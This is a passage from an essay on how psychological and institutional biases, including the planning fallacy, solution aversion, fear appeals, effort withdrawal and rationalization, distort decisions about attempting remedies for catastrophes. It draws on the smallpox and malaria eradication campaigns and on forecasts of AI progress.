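People who want to encourage an ambitious project often point out, correctly, that experts once thought smallpox could not be eradicated. The World Health Assembly only narrowly approved an intensified campaign in 1966, and Marcelino Candau, the head of the World Health Organization, thought it would fail because he believed eradication would require vaccinating practically everyone, even in the most remote places. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Candau was wrong partly because health workers found that they could stop outbreaks by tracing cases quickly and vaccinating the people around them.

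Malaria is the opposite case. The World Health Organization (WHO) began a campaign to eradicate it in 1955, the same year the malariologist Paul Russell published *Man's Mastery of Malaria*. The campaign relied heavily on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. It removed malaria from many countries, mostly richer or more temperate ones, but left out most of sub-Saharan Africa. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, reduced its cases to fewer than 20 in 1963 but had hundreds of thousands again by the end of the decade. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, parasites became resistant to drugs, and in 1969 the WHO gave up worldwide eradication as an immediate goal.

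In hindsight, smallpox looks clearly easier to eradicate than malaria. It had no animal host, its victims were easy to recognise, and one dose of vaccine gave years of protection. People can carry malaria without symptoms, and houses need repeated spraying. Some of this was known beforehand, so a careful planner could have rated smallpox as the better prospect. But pessimists could reasonably point out that campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever and yaws had fallen short, and that the malaria campaign was in trouble. A standard rule for estimating chances from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Counting all four campaigns as failures, this gives the next one a one in six chance of success. Smallpox killed around two million people a year, so even that chance was easily enough to justify trying.

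Neither story shows how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible. Suppose experts dismissed 200 goals, people attempted 50 of them anyway, and 5 attempts succeeded. A book about the five successes would make expert pessimism look worthless, even though the experts were right about 45 of the 50 attempts. Nobody would know how the other 150 would have turned out, but they were probably less promising than the 50 that people chose to attempt. Famous failures mislead in the same way. Buehler and colleagues introduce the planning fallacy with the Sydney Opera House, which opened ten years late and cost $102 million instead of $7 million. The case is memorable because it is extreme, and their samples of ordinary students are much better evidence.

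### Forecasters who underestimated AI

Forecasts made in advance avoid some of this selection. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's predictions against 18 months of AI progress.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
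| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

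Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He could not tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test more like a rise from 10% to 12%. It is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer.

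These errors are the opposite of the planning fallacy, except among company leaders. Buehler and colleagues also found that observers overestimated how long other people would take to finish a task, which fits this pattern because only the leaders were predicting their own companies' work. However, the leaders had also seen models that the public had not, which may be enough to explain the difference.

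The five large misses are weaker evidence than they seem. All of these forecasts depended on the same trend, so anyone who misjudged it would get several questions wrong at once. Forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most importantly, the forecasts were about how capable AI would become. These misses are a reason to expect dangerous capabilities sooner, but they do not show that people have also overestimated how hard it is to make AI safe.

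### Doubting the danger because of the remedy

People's judgement of a remedy sometimes affects their estimate of R, the catastrophe probability, though it should not. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that people doubt a problem when they dislike its usual remedy. In one of their four studies, Americans read the same statement about rising temperatures together with a proposed response. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the projected warming when the response was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market technology. Democrats' answers hardly changed.

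The pattern also appears among non-conservatives. In the study on crime, supporters of gun control were more sceptical about violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The climate comparison alone cannot show whether regulation lowered belief or free-market technology raised it, but either would be a mistake. Someone who already wants to restrict AI companies has a motive to find the danger convincing, and someone who opposes all regulation has a motive to dismiss it.

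Solution aversion makes people count the cost of a remedy twice. In the original worked example, the attempt was worth 20 units and cost 15. A person who dislikes the remedy might lower R from 50% to 20% for that reason alone. The attempt then seems worth only 8 units, so the person rejects it after subtracting the cost of 15. If the dislike is justified, it should be counted only in c.

Campbell and Kay studied remedies that people found unwelcome, not remedies that people expected to fail. Expecting a remedy to fail might have a similar effect, since it is unpleasant to believe in a danger that nobody can remove. The best evidence on this comes from research on frightening messages.

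### Fear with and without a workable response

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers on fear appeals, with 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, the frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. They worked better when they also told people that they could carry out the recommended response and that it would help, but they had some effect without that. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, says in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that they found no identifiable circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, although many campaigners worry that frightening people makes them stop listening.

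Later evidence suggests that assuring people that the response works changes their behaviour, and that also assuring them that they can carry it out seems to add little. This would make f more important than s to an audience, but most of the research concerns health advice, such as getting a vaccine or giving up smoking, where f is close to 1. The experiments tested nothing like a message admitting that a remedy has a one in five chance of being feasible.

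Changing people's behaviour is also harder than changing what they say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people got vaccinated against tetanus.

The best-known evidence that hopelessness causes denial comes from studies that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who ran them, later described as underpowered, meaning too small to give a reliable answer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes their first experiment, with 97 undergraduates at Berkeley. Dire messages about global warming made people more sceptical if they strongly believed that the world is just, whereas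 messages that offered solutions made them less sceptical. Feinberg and Willer acknowledged the lack of power ten years later, with two colleagues, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), which proposed replications with a total of 6,860 people. The original result should therefore carry little weight against the 248 samples in which Albarracín's group found no sign of backfire.

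Larger experiments on climate messages have had mixed results. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) tested 11 short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A text designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12 percentage points, more than any other intervention. But no intervention increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced it.

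*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches to encouraging advocacy among 31,324 US residents. Participants did brief online exercises, such as writing about patriotic reasons to protect the environment. Positive messages encouraged collective action most, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). A message can be positive without claiming that the problem is easy, so this finding doesn't justify overstating the chance of success. It is also unclear how long the effect of a few minutes' writing would last.

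Together, these studies give campaigners little justification for hiding a danger. Frightening information seems to be good at getting people's attention but much less effective at getting them to work on the problem, and that work matters most when a remedy may take decades.

### When effort stops

Motivational intensity theory, which Jack Brehm and Elizabeth Self set out in *The Intensity of Motivation* (1989), is the theory that deals most directly with difficulty and effort. It assumes that people try to avoid wasting energy, so they put in only as much effort as a task seems to require. Their effort rises steadily with the task's apparent difficulty until the task seems impossible or seems to need more effort than success is worth to them, at which point they stop trying.

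Researchers usually test this theory with mental tasks that last a few minutes. They measure effort through changes in blood pressure or in how strongly the heart contracts, because people's reports of their effort are unreliable. In a typical experiment, participants memorise strings of letters at several levels of difficulty, one of which is impossible. The physical signs of effort increase with difficulty as long as success is possible, and are low at the impossible level. In a 2016 review, Michael Richter, Guido Gendolla and Rex Wright concluded that three decades of experiments mostly supported the theory, but left open several questions about how people judge difficulty.

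Stopping is sensible when people know the difficulty, but it causes problems when they wrongly believe they know it. Suppose success is worth up to 100 units of effort, and one official estimates that a remedy would take 95 units while another estimates 105. The first would commit 95 units and the second none, although neither can estimate the difficulty to within a factor of ten. Grace complains that people who worked for years on alignment dropped the idea of slowing AI at the first obstacle. Their behavior would fit this pattern if slowing AI had seemed to them to require slightly more effort than it was worth.

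The theory makes a more hopeful prediction for tasks of unknown difficulty. People cannot match their effort to the difficulty of such a task, so their effort should depend on how much success matters to them. Experiments that varied the size of the reward support this. People might therefore work harder on a remedy that could prevent a catastrophe if they are told that its difficulty is unknown than if they are confidently told that it is nearly impossible. Nobody has shown that this holds for work that lasts years. Unlike a memory task, a remedy could also backfire, so a society should not always want more effort.

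### Accepting what seems inevitable

A person who stops trying may also start to think the outcome is not so bad. Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested this in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002) by surveying 288 people just before the 2000 US presidential election and varying how likely each candidate seemed to win. Republicans and Democrats both rated a Bush or Gore presidency as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if they opposed the candidate, but people without a party preference did not. In a second study, 203 students showed a similar pattern in their views on a change in tuition fees, but only when the change was large enough to matter to them.

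If this happened with catastrophes, a high R would lower people's estimate of L, and they would undervalue prevention most when the danger was greatest. However, the election finding may not apply to catastrophes, because people would probably find it much harder to see something good in a flooded city than in a president they voted against.

Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) also suggests that expectation changes attitudes less than Kay's experiments imply. She compared people's attitudes shortly before and after a change took effect. San Franciscans became more favourable to a ban on selling plastic water bottles once it began, although they had known for some time that it was coming. Americans' views of Donald Trump's presidency improved after his inauguration, even among people who disliked him. In Ontario, smokers affected by a new smoking ban remembered smoking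 less in the places it covered than they had previously reported.

So people seem to do much of their adjusting when something becomes a fact. This is mildly reassuring for catastrophes that have not happened, because people may go on disliking them until they do. It is less reassuring for gradual ones, because the residents of a city that loses a little coast every decade could get used to each loss in turn. A country may also come to accept a risky technology because it is already in use.

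### Victims beyond help

Partial remedies can feel less satisfying because they draw attention to what they leave undone. In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) report experiments in which people could help some children in danger but not others. Thinking about the children they could not help made participants feel less good about helping the rest. The researchers call this "pseudoinefficacy" because the help was no less effective.

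*Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* reports that some people help less when they learn of children beyond their reach, while others become more determined to help those they can. These reactions could offset each other in an average even if both are strong, so a charity that stopped mentioning the wider problem might lose some of its keenest supporters.

A sea wall that protects 50 towns is worth the same to those towns whether 10 or 500 others have no protection. The other towns matter to the decision only if the same money would protect them better, or if the 50 towns could not survive without them. A government that abandons the wall because it is only a partial remedy may be reacting to disappointment about the unprotected towns rather than to the wall's value.

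### From individuals to institutions

Institutions have accountants, rules and rival departments, so they do not necessarily share the biases of the people in them. The planning fallacy is the bias that most clearly affects institutions as well as individuals. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which teams of professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take. They add that groups often make more extreme judgements than individuals do. They also point out that promoters of large public projects may deliberately underestimate costs to win approval, which is a separate problem that better forecasting methods would not solve.

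Institutions can make the error worse even when nobody in them is biased. Suppose five teams estimate the cost of a remedy, which will be 100 units whichever team does the work. Their errors are random, with a standard deviation of 20 units. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 77, so a government that always chooses the cheapest plan should expect to pay about 30% more than the estimate. Similarly, a funder that always chooses the most confident team will, on average, overestimate feasibility.

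Solution aversion probably affects governments too, at least in democracies, because elected politicians have ideological commitments of their own and depend on voters who share the aversion. Excessive certainty probably affects them as well, since officials often prefer advisers who give a single figure.

The case for applying findings about feelings and physical effort to institutions is weaker. A ministry's budget for a hard project does not collapse because one official becomes discouraged, but its funding rules could produce the same sudden drop, for example if it rejects every proposal with less than a 10% chance of success. Pseudoinefficacy should affect a charity that depends on individual donors more than an agency that ranks projects by lives saved per dollar. The research on fear appeals is about persuading the public, so it is a poor guide to how a treasury would respond to the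 same information.

### Procedures that reduce the errors

The standard remedy for the planning fallacy is reference-class forecasting, in which the forecaster starts from the distribution of outcomes among similar past projects. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, and British transport planners have used a version of it since the mid-2000s. Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends a strict form, in which the forecaster asks how long similar projects took and ignores all the special features of the new one.

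Buehler and colleagues tested a milder form on 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise. One group predicted when they would finish. Another first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group recalled this and then described how the present exercise might follow the same pattern.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days | Finished by the predicted time |
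|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recall only | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recall linked to the present task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Remembering the past made no difference unless the students also connected it to the task. The full procedure removed the optimism but did not make the predictions more accurate, because the students were now too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. Asking the thesis students for a worst-case date had a similar effect.

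Removing a bias without improving accuracy mainly helps planners who fund many projects. An agency that funded 100 such exercises would underestimate the total time by about 130 days with the first group's predictions, but by only about 10 with the third's, because most of the third group's errors would cancel out. A society that attempts one remedy for one catastrophe can't rely on errors cancelling out, so it can only keep a larger reserve.

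The experiment also counts against the strict form of the method. The students said they usually finished about 1.3 days before a deadline. If they had applied that directly, they would have predicted about 9.2 days on average, 2.5 days more than the 6.7 they actually took. The group that ignored the past was too optimistic by 1.3 days, which is a smaller error. Past experience is a good starting point, but people sometimes have sound reasons to depart from it.

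For a new kind of remedy, the hardest step is choosing the reference class. The Thwaites curtain could belong with flood barriers, offshore pipelines or untried geoengineering proposals, and each would suggest a different cost and chance of success. A forecaster can work out the estimates for all three and see whether the decision changes. Each class should also include abandoned projects, because counting only finished ones sets f to 1. A forecaster who relies on a chain of convenient assumptions to reject every unfavourable class is probably forecasting from the plan again.

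A different procedure, meant to counter solution aversion, is to write down an estimate of R before anyone discusses remedies. One group could judge the danger and another could decide what to do about it. This would take little effort, and the experiments by Campbell and Kay give some reason to think it would help, but it is untested as a way of making decisions. It may not work for familiar dangers such as climate change, because most people already know that the proposed remedies include taxes and regulation and cannot judge the danger without thinking of them.

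Outside forecasters can also help because they are less attached to the plan, though observers tend to be too pessimistic about other people's work, as many were about AI. Until recently, good outside forecasts were slow and expensive. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, so even a small organisation could get an independent estimate before it commits.

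However, deciding whether to attempt a remedy requires a less standard kind of forecast, which estimates how likely the catastrophe is if people make the attempt and how likely it is if they don't. Alexander lists conditional questions like these among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. They are hard to score because only one of the two conditions ever comes true. A funder could instead ask for forecasts of early steps, such as whether a section of curtain will survive a winter in the sea, and give more weight to forecasters who get those right. This approach is also untested for remedies of this kind, and forecasters who predict early steps well may not be as good at predicting whether the whole remedy will work.
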